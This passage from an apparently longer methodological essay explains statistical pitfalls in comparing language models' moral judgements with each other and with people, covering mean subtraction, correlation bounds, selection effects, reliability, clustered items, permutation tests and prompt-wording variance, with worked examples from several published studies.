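Subtraction reveals the disagreement between A and B, but it also gives a negative correlation between A and C, which rank all six acts in the same order. This is partly because C's ratings have a narrow spread. C rates bad acts less severely than the other models do and good acts more severely, which looks like a distinctive moral outlook after subtraction. Rescaling the ratings before subtraction removes this effect, and A and C become identical again.

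Rescaling doesn't cure the other fault, which comes from having so few models. The deviations on each item sum to zero, so if one model is above the average, others have to be below it. For $k$ models whose deviations have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the sum must also be zero:

$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,\bar{r}\,\sigma^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{r} = -\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

When models' opinions are unrelated, the average centred correlation between pairs is −0.5 for three models, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. With only two models it is always −1, whether or not their opinions are related. In a study of five models, a centred correlation of zero is therefore a sign of some similarity.

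One fix is to take the average from raters outside the pair. This avoids the forced negative values but introduces a smaller positive bias, because both models' deviations now contain the same quirks of the outside group. If that group has $m$ raters, all independent and equally variable, two unrelated models will have a correlation of $1/(m+1)$. The bias is negligible with a few hundred people but severe with C as the only outside rater, where the correlation between A and B is 0.45 instead of −0.59.

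The choice of whose average to subtract affects which similarities the correlations can show. The couples study calculated separate averages for men and women, and *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* standardised its Czech and Estonian data within four groups defined by sex and age. For language models, the main choice is between the average model and the average person. Suppose every model rated eating meat 4 points more severely than people do. Deviations from the average model would hide this difference because all the models share it. Deviations from the average person would show it for every model, and the models would rightly correlate partly because of it. The average model is therefore the right baseline for finding out which models resemble each other more than the rest, while the average person is needed to find out whether models have something in common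 that people lack.

Subtraction also removes the most stable part of the ratings. The remainder has a larger share of noise, which pulls correlations towards zero, so a low centred correlation may just reflect too few repeated measurements.

Some papers keep the average in rather than subtracting it. *A comparison of mean partialing and dual-hypothesis testing to evaluate stereotype effects* tests the raw similarity against two baselines, zero and the similarity that would arise by chance. For models, one could compare a pair with all the other pairs in the matrix. The 0.80 between A and B is far above zero but no higher than for any other pair, so it gives no reason to think these two are especially close. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* adds each profile's positivity to the statistical model as a separate predictor.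 That works when similarity is supposed to predict something else, such as how happy a couple is, but it is less useful when the goal is to measure the similarity itself.

### What a correlation with people already settles

Many studies report how well each model correlates with average human ratings, but not how well the models correlate with each other. The correlations with human ratings limit what the correlations between models can be. If two models both correlate highly enough with the human average, they must also correlate highly with each other. Weaker correlations don't guarantee this, because two variables can each correlate with a third but not with each other (Yasenov, 2022, *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive*).

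The reason is geometric. Subtract each rater's own mean from their ratings and treat the result as an arrow, with one dimension per item. Pearson's correlation is then the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, uses the law of cosines for triangles on a sphere: if $a$ is the angle between the first and second arrows, $b$ the angle between the second and third, and $c$ the angle between the first and third, then

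$$\cos c = \cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b \cos\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two arcs. Since $\cos\gamma$ can't be lower than −1, three raters A, B and C must satisfy

$$r_{AC} \geq r_{AB}\, r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}.$$

The three raters in the invented table pass this check. A and C correlate at 1.00, so the square root is zero, and B's correlation with C must equal its correlation with A, which is 0.80.

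Now let B stand for the average human ratings and A and C for any two models. If both models correlate at 0.98 with people, they must correlate at 0.92 or more with each other. If both correlate at 0.90 with people, the minimum falls to 0.62, and at 0.80 it is 0.28. Once both correlations with people drop below about 0.71, the two models could be negatively correlated with each other. The bound holds only when all three comparisons use the same items and the same human averages, so it doesn't apply to figures from different studies.

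Most of the models in *Value Entanglement* correlated with people at 0.97 to 0.99, so by this bound they must agree closely with one another. The lowest correlation was 0.91, for Gemma 2 9B. Such close agreement is less remarkable because the items are easy to judge. The 68 sentences describe only 17 acts, each in four versions with increasingly bad grammar. Seven acts are plainly good, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, seven are plainly bad, such as attacking a crowded venue to maximise casualties, and three are neutral, such as taking the lift instead of the stairs.

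A respondent that sorted these acts only into good (+1), neutral (0) and bad (−1) would correlate with the human averages at about 0.97, higher than Gemma 2 9B did. The correlation would still be about 0.9 for a respondent that got each group's average right but reversed every difference people see within the groups, for example by rating stealing medication from a patient as less bad than taking credit for a colleague's work. The items suit the study's purpose of testing whether moral content distorts ratings of grammar and price, but they are too easy to show whether two models share moral views beyond those almost everybody accepts.

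A better use of the three correlations is to ask where the models fall between the minimum and 1. The partial correlation does this. It removes from each model's ratings whatever a straight line fitted to the human averages can predict, then correlates the remainders:

$$r_{AC \cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

Partial correlation also allows for differences in spread, which plain subtraction doesn't. If two models each correlate at 0.98 with the average human ratings, a correlation of 0.98 with each other gives a partial correlation of 0.49, so they share a good deal beyond the human average. A correlation of 0.96 gives about zero, and 0.94 gives −0.52, which means the models tend to depart from the human average in opposite directions. Each change of 0.01 in the correlation between the models shifts the partial correlation by about 0.25.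 Published correlations with two decimals are therefore too coarse, and the partial correlation has to be calculated from the ratings themselves.

The 0.96 in the middle is $0.98 \times 0.98$. According to *when is correlation transitive*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, this product is a useful guess for the third correlation only when nothing else is known about how the three variables are related. That condition clearly fails for two models from the same developer.

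### When disagreement picks the items

If easy items hide disagreement, it makes sense to look at the hard ones separately. A recent comparison of five models shows why the choice of hard items matters so much.

Madur (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*: 15 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, 25 cases based on Moral Foundations Theory, ten pairs of paraphrases, ten sets of three that vary a person's age, religion or other characteristics, and ten current policy dilemmas. Each model judged every scenario three times in "instant" mode, with reasoning off or minimal, and three times in a light "thinking" mode, in which it generates reasoning before answering. Both modes used the same underlying model. Each reply gave a yes-or-no verdict and a self-reported ethical framework, chosen from a list of six (utilitarian, deontological and so on). Of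 3,000 calls, 2,963 returned a usable reply.

Across all the scenarios, Krippendorff's alpha for the verdicts was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. Madur then separated the 79 scenarios on which all five models gave the same instant verdict from the 21 on which at least one dissented. On those 21, alpha rose from 0.08 in instant mode to 0.23 in thinking mode, and the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Ten of the 21 scenarios moved towards agreement, four moved away and seven did not change. Madur treats this result cautiously because the test on the number of agreeing pairs gave p = 0.026, which would not be significant after correction for the twenty or so comparisons in the study, and the 95% interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36.

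Reasoning changed few verdicts within any one model, but changed the named framework more often:

| Model | Scenarios with a changed verdict | Scenarios with a changed framework | Average reasoning tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

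(A token is a word or part of a word.) The models are hard to compare with each other because, as the last column shows, "thinking" meant eighty times as much text for Qwen as for Claude. Much of the change in framework could also be ordinary variation between replies. When Madur repeated a question in the same mode, the framework varied on 4 to 22 scenarios out of 100, depending on the model and mode, and the verdict varied on up to 7. No single model showed a significant shift towards one framework. Still, verdicts can agree even when the labels for the reasons behind them are quite unstable.

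Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten paraphrase pairs. With reasoning, the number of inconsistent demographic sets, out of ten, fell from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and from three to one for DeepSeek. These are changes of only one or two sets per model.

The figure that readers will probably remember is the 0.08, which Madur describes as close to chance. Madur acknowledges that perfect agreement on the other 79 scenarios is true by construction, but treats the size of the disagreement on the 21 as a substantive finding. Most of it is mechanical too. With five models and at least one dissenter, no more than six of the ten pairs can agree. If every split were four to one, and the verdicts were evenly balanced overall, alpha would be

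$$1 - \frac{0.40}{0.505} = 0.21,$$

and it couldn't go any higher. Five tossed coins, counting only the tosses on which they don't all match, would score about −0.06. The observed 0.08 is roughly halfway between those two values. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs also implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter, so on most of the "disputed" items four of the five models agreed.

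Models could produce similar numbers without any moral disagreement. If five models had identical views but each gave the wrong verdict on a random 5% of scenarios, they would fail to be unanimous on about 23 scenarios in 100. If the verdicts were balanced, alpha would be about 0.81 overall and about 0.17 on those 23. The real models split three to two on about six scenarios, where random slips would produce about two, and their verdicts rarely changed on repetition, so some of their disagreements are probably real. But a low alpha on items selected for disagreement is not evidence of real disagreement.

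Selection probably also explains some of the apparent benefit of reasoning. If items are picked because models disagreed on them, a second measurement will tend to show less disagreement, whatever changed in between. Agreement on items picked for unanimity can only stay the same or fall. Here, disagreement fell on the disputed scenarios, while four of the 79 unanimous scenarios had a dissenter in thinking mode. Across all scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to about 91%. A fairer test would use one batch of replies to pick the disputed items and a fresh batch to measure agreement in each mode.

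Letting the models pick also groups some hard dilemmas with the easy cases, because the split depends only on whether the models agreed. The five models were unanimous on nine of the ten policy dilemmas, including those on gene editing of embryos, autonomous weapons and predictive policing. Madur writes that the 21 scenarios match the cases that moral philosophy treats as contested, and names these three among them, but the list of the 21 in the paper's appendix includes only one policy dilemma, the one about AI safety and the race for capability. People certainly disagree about autonomous weapons, so unanimity on dilemmas like that is much better evidence that the models share something beyond common sense than unanimity on easy cases is.

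### Choosing contested items in advance

A contested item is one on which informed people disagree, and one has to establish this without looking at the models' answers.

An early study, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), questioned 28 models, all long superseded, on two sets of scenarios. For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 drafted scenarios with one good and one bad option, and three annotators judged whether one option was clearly preferable, which left 687 scenarios. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, used another language model to generate many more, and reviewed the results themselves, which left 680. One dilemma is whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. No annotators checked whether people disagree about the second set, so its ambiguity depends on the researchers' judgement.

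Scherrer and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to choose each action, averaged over six ways of asking. On the ambiguous set, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all correlated with each other at 0.75 or more. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster, made up of open-source models and two from the company AI21. The low correlations make the high ones informative, because a leftover profile shared by all the models should have raised both. However, the researchers calculated these correlations only for models whose answers were both consistent and confident. This again selects by outcome, this time among models, and may have made the clusters look tidier than they would among all 28.

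Labelling items as easy or hard before testing the models also reveals disagreement on items that people find easy. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a basketball player can fake a foul to win a free throw. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports that 11 of the 28 models preferred to fake it. Sorting scenarios by how much the models agreed would have classed this one as hard, when in fact some models had departed from a human consensus.

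Letting a large number of people vote is better still. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They had a model rewrite each post to disguise its origin, and kept 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human verdicts each. These verdicts give each dilemma a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. The team then asked a model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and measured the gap between the share of human verdicts and the share of model replies that called the behaviour acceptable.

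The gap between models and people was small where at least 90% of people agreed. Near an even split, it rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and about 0.3 for a pool of models from several developers. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgement only where consensus is high. Some of that rise is built into the measure, however. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do, so it would look worse as human opinion divided. The result shows that models are less divided than people are, which matters for anyone who wants advice that reflects the range of opinion, but it doesn't show that models' typical verdict differs from people's.

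The consensus scores are more useful than the gap for comparing models with each other. One could calculate alpha between models separately for dilemmas with 90%, 70% and 50% human agreement. If alpha stayed high in the 50% group, human consensus couldn't explain the models' agreement there.

Another approach is to check, one item at a time, whether models differ from one another less than people do. The shared profile can't affect this comparison, because it consists of differences between items. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports data of roughly this kind. About 250 people and 26 models gave a legally reasonable figure for 25 quantities, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25, and in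 most of those cases the models' answers were closer together. Nearly all the models, for example, said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. On some quantities, though, the models varied more than people. When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, the median distance from the middle answer was 60 days for the models and 8 for people.

This comparison is usable as a description. The researchers pooled 20 answers from each model, so the spread reflects both differences between models and randomness in each model's replies. A single answer from each person likewise mixes stable opinion with passing whim. The significance tests are harder to trust because they treat 20 answers from one model as if they came from 20 respondents, and the 26 models come from only six developers. Taking one median per model would give a cleaner estimate of how much the models differ.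 The subject matter is also a limitation, since a reasonable interest rate is hardly a moral question, and 24 hours' notice may be a rule that appeared in the models' training data.

Patel and colleagues also compared whole sets of answers, using cosine similarity over all 25 questions. They found the models slightly closer to men than to women (0.702 against 0.695), with similarly small leanings towards white, older and more educated respondents. They rescaled each question to a common range but didn't subtract the average human answer, so both figures largely reflect the profile that men and women share. Subtracting that average first would better test whether the models lean towards either group.

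## Noise, small samples and dependent data

Once the shared profile is gone, the remaining differences between two models are often small, and some of them are noise. If B rated the white lie 6 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, its disagreement with A about white lies might be an accident of the day. Reliability measures how much of the variation in a model's ratings comes back when somebody repeats the measurement:

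$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{stable}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{stable}}$ is the variance across items of the model's expected rating (its average over infinitely many repetitions), and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of single ratings around each item's expected rating.

The reliability formula includes the spread of the items, so a noisy model can have excellent reliability on a set of widely differing items. In *Value Entanglement*, Qwen2.5 32B's repeated moral ratings of the same sentence had a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The standard errors suggest that about 15 ratings were averaged per sentence. These averages had a reliability of 1.00 because the sentences described acts as different as kidney donation and attacks on crowds. If the standard deviation across sentences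 had been only 1 point, averaging the same number of ratings would have given a reliability of about 0.78.

### Where the noise comes from

The most familiar source of noise is sampling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum three times each, at a moderate temperature (the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word). GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of the dilemmas and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. Different models agreed with each other on only 63% to 77%, so sampling explains just part of their disagreement. The unstable verdicts were mostly on ambiguous dilemmas, which are also the most useful for comparing models.

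At temperature 0 a model always takes the most probable word, yet hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces this to servers processing many users' requests in batches. The batch affects the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that models with probabilities near 0 or 1 and models that give short answers are less sensitive to such effects. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), several versions of Grok rated the credibility of one ethnonationalist statement 20 times each at temperature 0. Grok 3 gave 30 every time, but the ratings from Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which generates reasoning before answering, ranged from 25 to 70.

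Identical answers to a repeated prompt don't prove reliability, because the provider may have stored the first answer and sent it again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to allow for this caching.

Keeping the answer options in a fixed order also creates false stability, because a model that leans towards the first option will do so on every repetition. In Huang's yes-or-no questions, both Google models leaned towards the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable lean favoured the last. If the order varies from item to item but is the same for all models, two Claude models will look more alike than their moral views warrant. Averaging over both orders removes most of this bias. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) measured consistency under reversed options separately from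 consistency under alternate wordings, which is sensible because a model can be consistent under one change but not the other.

The model itself may also change. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times analysis that put an ideology survey to Grok over time. By July 2025, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. An average over all the questions would have hidden much of that movement.

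Such changes can occur even when the model name is fixed. Huang sent matched questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again in August, under an identifier that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. The effect of option order roughly halved, though this was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, while the yes-no bias stayed at exactly −0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about vets. Huang could not tell which part of the serving system had changed, and recommends repeating some of the old questions before merging data from different dates. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, re-sending prompts after a month produced detectable differences in only 2 of 41 comparisons, about what chance would give. But one model's result in one condition had shifted by 29 percentage points on identical prompts, so the researchers collected those answers again.

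### Six models, five sessions each

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, measured the test-retest reliability of six models' moral profiles. They used 90 short vignettes, each describing a violation of one moral foundation (the five listed earlier, plus liberty). The models rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale and added a one-sentence justification. Each model rated all 90 vignettes in each of five sessions within five hours, in a different random order each time. This produced 450 ratings per model and 2,700 in all.

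| Model | One session | Average of five sessions | Least reliable foundation (one session) | Most reliable foundation (one session) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.767 | 0.943 | Authority, 0.399 | Sanctity, 0.843 |
| Claude | 0.760 | 0.941 | Authority, 0.549 | Sanctity, 0.814 |
| Grok 3 | 0.758 | 0.940 | Authority, 0.378 | Sanctity, 0.904 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.731 | 0.931 | Loyalty, 0.375 | Sanctity, 0.879 |
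| Mistral | 0.689 | 0.917 | Liberty, 0.286 | Sanctity, 0.900 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.505 | 0.836 | Loyalty, 0.049 | Fairness, 0.677 |

The one-session figures are intraclass correlations with the sessions in the role of raters, and the five-session figures are Cronbach's alpha. The two are linked by the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of $k$ repetitions from the reliability $\rho$ of one:

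$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Gemini's single-session reliability is 0.505, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of five sessions would have a reliability of $5 \times 0.505/(1 + 4 \times 0.505) = 0.84$. Reaching 0.95 would take six sessions for GPT-4 and 19 for Gemini.

Oliver and colleagues conclude that the profiles are mostly stable. That is fair for averages of five sessions, but about half of the variation in a single Gemini session is noise. The loyalty estimate of 0.049 is the lowest of 36, so it is probably low partly by luck. Reliability within a foundation is also lower when its vignettes all get similar ratings. Still, Gemini had the lowest estimate of the six models on every foundation, which is hard to attribute to luck.

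The figures also depend on the set-up. The researchers told the models in the opening prompt that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have raised reliability. They report a temperature of 0 but used public chat windows, which usually have no temperature setting, so some of the noise may come from ordinary sampling. The coefficients also measure only consistency, so they wouldn't fall if a model judged more severely throughout one session.

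### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in either rating vector pulls a correlation towards zero. It increases the variances in the denominator of Pearson's formula, but if the two models' noise is unrelated, it adds nothing on average to the covariance in the numerator. Charles Spearman published the resulting formula in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y},$$

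where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two vectors. With a true correlation of 0.95, reliabilities of 0.6 yield an observed 0.57, and reliabilities of 0.95 yield 0.90. If GPT-4 and Gemini had identical stable opinions about the 90 vignettes, one session from each would give a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.767 \times 0.505} = 0.62$. Averages of five sessions would give 0.89.

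Dividing the observed correlation by the square root turns this into a correction for attenuation. It can go wrong in several ways.

The correction must use the reliabilities of the same numbers that were correlated. In the earlier example, the shared profile had a standard deviation of 4 points and each model's own deviations had one of 2. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 point is added, the raw ratings have a reliability of 20/21, or 0.95, but the deviations have a reliability of only 4/5, or 0.80. Using 0.95 to correct a correlation between deviations would correct it too little.

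Noise that models share causes the opposite error. Oliver and colleagues used the same five vignette orders for all six models. If models rate an act more harshly straight after a mild one, all six may do so in the same session. This would lower each model's reliability but raise the correlation between models, so the correction for unreliability would overestimate their agreement.

The corrected correlation is useless when reliabilities are very low. For Gemini and Claude on single sessions of the loyalty vignettes, the correction would multiply the observed correlation by six, so a correlation of 0.20 would become an impossible 1.20. The correction also multiplies the width of the interval.

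Repeating identical prompts misses the variation that comes from wording. In Huang's data, resampling accounted for about 10% of the variance between equivalent versions of a rating question in the median configuration, and the version accounted for the rest. Reliability estimated from identical prompts would therefore greatly overstate how closely another researcher's results would match with a different prompt. Repeating the question more times in varied forms is a better remedy than applying a larger correction. The uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for someone who asks a model once and acts on the reply, because that reply includes the noise.

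### How many items a claim rests on

Repetition can't make up for a short list of items. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}}.$$

The 95% interval is $z$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with both limits converted back to correlations. For $r = 0.91$, $z$ is 1.53. The interval runs from 0.66 to 0.98 with 10 items, and from 0.88 to 0.93 with 140, the number that Zheng and colleagues used. Ten is realistic because some researchers reduce each model to ten value scores and then report correlations such as 0.91 and 0.99. With 10 items, the intervals for those two correlations overlap. $n$ is still 10 even if each score is based on thousands of answers. In the invented table, the correlation of 0.80 between A and B has an interval from −0.03 to 0.98.

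The interval shows how much $r$ might change with other items of the same kind, so it makes sense only if the items resemble a random sample from a larger set. If the items are ten values that make up a complete theory, they aren't a sample, and the uncertainty that matters is how well each score measures its value. The formula also assumes that ratings are roughly normally distributed, but moral ratings often cluster at both ends of the scale.

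### Items that repeat each other

Fisher's formula assumes that the items are independent. If each of the six invented acts were written in four wordings, and A and B each gave the same rating to all four wordings of an act, the correlation would stay at 0.80. But with $n = 24$ the interval would shrink to between 0.59 and 0.91, even though the extra ratings would add no new information about the models.

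Real item sets have the same problem. In *Value Entanglement*, a correlation of 0.97 has an interval of 0.95 to 0.98 if one counts all 68 sentences as independent, but 0.92 to 0.99 if one counts only the 17 acts behind them. Madur's 100 scenarios contain 70 distinct situations, and the rest are paraphrases and variants. Judgements of items from the same moral category can also be correlated, because a model that is strict about one disloyal act is probably strict about others.

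A rough guide to the loss is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is how strongly the contributions of items in one cluster correlate. For 140 items in clusters of four with $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number is 56, and the interval around 0.91 widens to between 0.85 and 0.95.

Resampling whole clusters avoids guessing $\rho$. With 35 clusters, one draws 35 at random with replacement, takes every item in each drawn cluster together with both models' ratings, and recalculates the correlation, redoing any subtraction of item means. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval tends to be too narrow when there are fewer than about 20 clusters. With only five or six moral categories, it's better to report the correlation within each category and check how the overall correlation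 changes when each is left out in turn.

Huang follows this approach. The study has 1.35 million answers, but its intervals come from resampling the dilemmas, of which there are at most 18. The number of independent dilemmas is even smaller, because at least five of the stories appear twice, once as an action and once as an omission. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort scored 0.55 and 0.49 on the two versions of one story about medicine.

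Repeated ratings of the same vignette by the same model are also clustered. Oliver and colleagues compared the models with a regression that allows for some vignettes being worse than others, but not for a model consistently rating a particular vignette unusually high or low. The regression therefore treats five ratings of one vignette by one model as five independent pieces of evidence. This makes differences between models look more certain than they are, such as DeepSeek rating sanctity vignettes more severely than Gemini (2.92 against 2.36 on a scale from 0 to 4).

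### Ten statements about Grok

An item set can be small, extreme and dependent all at once. Dolan (2025), in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, describes an experiment by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia to test whether Grok's judgements differ from its competitors'. Rayner gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat ten polarising statements in five incompatible pairs. One pair stated that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is about 4.5 billion years old. The other pairs covered evolution, the origin of life, climate change and Donald Trump's honesty. Rayner prompted each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant" and either argue that the statement was true, argue that it was false, or decline.

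All five models gave the same verdict on nine of the ten statements. They disagreed only about whether life is likely to arise quickly on Earth-like planets. None declined to answer.

The models were unanimous on nine of the ten statements, but the statements aren't independent. For example, a model that puts the Earth's age at 4.5 billion years can hardly also accept 6,000. The ten statements pose five questions, and the models were unanimous throughout on four. An exact 95% interval for the underlying rate of unanimity is 55% to nearly 100% for nine out of ten, but 28% to 99% for four out of five. Even the wider interval assumes that the questions are a random sample, and Rayner chose them because they divide Americans. Evidence still settles most of them, so models that shared only a knowledge of textbook science and fact-checking would agree. The result counts against the idea that Grok-4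 rejects mainstream science, which is roughly what Rayner set out to test, but it is weak evidence about agreement on moral or political questions that evidence can't settle. Rayner also accepts that the statements measure a liberal-conservative difference more than "wokeness", the word in the preprint's title.

Other items do separate some versions of Grok from the rest. For the ethnonationalist statement in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast gave average credibility scores of 70 to 75, while Grok 3, Grok 4 and the models from other companies gave scores between 15 and 35. *Is friendly AI an attractor?*, a LessWrong post, tested 22 models on which changes to themselves they would prefer. The correlation measuring a preference for better-aligned changes was 0.62 to 0.72 for Anthropic's models and 0.037 for Grok 4.1. Rayner's finding about Grok-4 is compatible with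 both results, but it doesn't extend to every Grok model.

### Pairs of models are not separate observations

Comparing 23 model configurations gives $23 \times 22/2 = 253$ pairs, but far fewer than 253 independent observations, because each configuration belongs to 22 of the pairs. In Huang's panel of 23 configurations, the squared correlation between two configurations' stances on the dilemmas averaged 0.67 over all pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, which ordered the dilemmas unusually, averaged 0.20 with the other 22, and without it the overall average is 0.72. A test that treats pairs as independent would count this one unusual configuration as 22 separate findings. The 23 configurations are also only ten models, from three developers, run at different reasoning settings.

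Nathan Mantel's permutation test, from 1967, handles the dependence when the question is whether similarity goes with something else, such as a common developer or (as some researchers claim) larger size. One table holds the similarity of every pair, and a second holds the other property, e.g. 1 for two models from the same developer and 0 otherwise. The researcher correlates the two tables over all pairs, then shuffles the models' names in one of them, moving each row together with its column, and correlates again. If $b$ of $N$ shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the original,

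$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}.$$

Each model's 22 similarities stay together, so an unusual model remains unusual in every shuffle and can't pass for many independent findings.

The test has little power with few models. If A and B came from one developer and C from another, the names could be assigned in only three distinguishable ways, so an exact $p$ could never be lower than one third. Shuffling also assumes that the names are interchangeable if the claim is false. That assumption fails if, for example, one developer makes all the largest models, because similarity among that developer's models would then look like an effect of size. Shuffling only among models from the same developer helps if each developer has several.

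The Mantel test does not give a confidence interval for an average similarity, but resampling the models does. Each round draws 23 models with replacement and averages the similarity over their pairs, leaving out pairs of a model and its own copy because they would correlate at 1. Resampling whole model families would account for the similarity within them, but Huang's panel has only three developers, too few for this, so its average describes those models and not frontier models in general. A fuller analysis resamples both items and models in each round, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty from both.

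### Many comparisons at once

A table of 253 similarities also offers many chances for a false finding. If no two models had anything in common beyond the shared profile, a 5% test on every pair would still flag about 13 of them. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0002 here and misses many real similarities. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

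$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\, q.$$

The first $k$ results then count as findings. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applied this procedure to 101 features of writing style with $q = 0.05$, and counted a change only if it appeared in all three training runs.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. For pairs that share models, a permutation threshold is safer. It comes from shuffling the items separately within each model's row, recording the highest correlation among all pairs, and repeating the process. A pair's observed correlation must then exceed most of those highest values, whatever the dependence between pairs.

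Huang does not adjust the 95% intervals for multiple comparisons, and argues that the largest biases are too big for a correction to erase. That is reasonable for a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no", but it is weaker support for the claim that each of the 23 configurations has at least one bias. The main display has a dozen such intervals per configuration. If they were independent, nearly half of all unbiased configurations would appear to have at least one bias by chance.

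Correcting significance thresholds doesn't make the estimates themselves less inflated. The most similar pair out of 253 probably ranks first partly by chance and would tend to look less similar in new data. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* followed its first analysis with a confirmation round that included new items, with the sample size fixed in advance and one main comparison per test. To show that two particular models are unusually close, results on new items would be more convincing than a smaller p-value on the old ones.

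## How prompt wording and context change the comparison

Repeating a question shows whether A and B disagree again about white lies and meat, but not whether they would also disagree when asked a different question. Suppose the invented ratings came from asking "How wrong is this act?", and another researcher asks "How strongly should people disapprove of this act?" Here are two possible outcomes for the disputed acts, with all other ratings unchanged.

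| Model and question | White lie | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| A, first question | 2 | 6 |
| B, first question | 6 | 2 |
| A, second question, stable case | 2 | 6 |
| B, second question, stable case | 6 | 2 |
| A, second question, unstable case | 6 | 2 |
| B, second question, unstable case | 2 | 6 |

In the stable case, A and B consistently differ in their judgements of the two acts. In the unstable case, A's answers to the two questions correlate at 0.80, the same as A's and B's answers to either question. The two models' answers are identical when averaged over both questions. A researcher who asked only the first question couldn't tell the two cases apart.

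A claimed difference between two models should be larger than the change in a single model's answers when it is given an equally reasonable prompt that asks the same thing.

### Splitting the variation into parts

Let $y_{ijpr}$ be the rating that model $j$ gives to item $i$ under prompt $p$ on repetition $r$. Adding prompts to the decomposition that Kriegmair and Wulff used gives

$$y_{ijpr} = \mu + I_i + M_j + P_p + (MI)_{ij} + (IP)_{ip} + (MP)_{jp} + (MIP)_{ijp} + \epsilon_{ijpr}.$$

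| Part | What it looks like in the ratings |
|---|---|
| Item, $I$ | All models rate torture as worse than a white lie under every prompt |
| Model, $M$ | C gives higher ratings than A on average |
| Prompt, $P$ | One wording raises all ratings from all models |
| Model by prompt, $MP$ | That wording raises B's ratings but not A's |
| Item by prompt, $IP$ | All models rate eating meat as worse when the prompt mentions animals |
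| Model by item, $MI$ | A is harsher on meat than other models are, under every prompt |
| Model by item by prompt, $MIP$ | A is harsher on meat than other models are, but only under one prompt |

The item part of the variation is the pattern of judgements that the models share, and the model part is how severely each model judges in general. The model-by-item part matters most here, because a moral view that sets one model apart from others concerns particular acts and stays the same when the phrasing changes.

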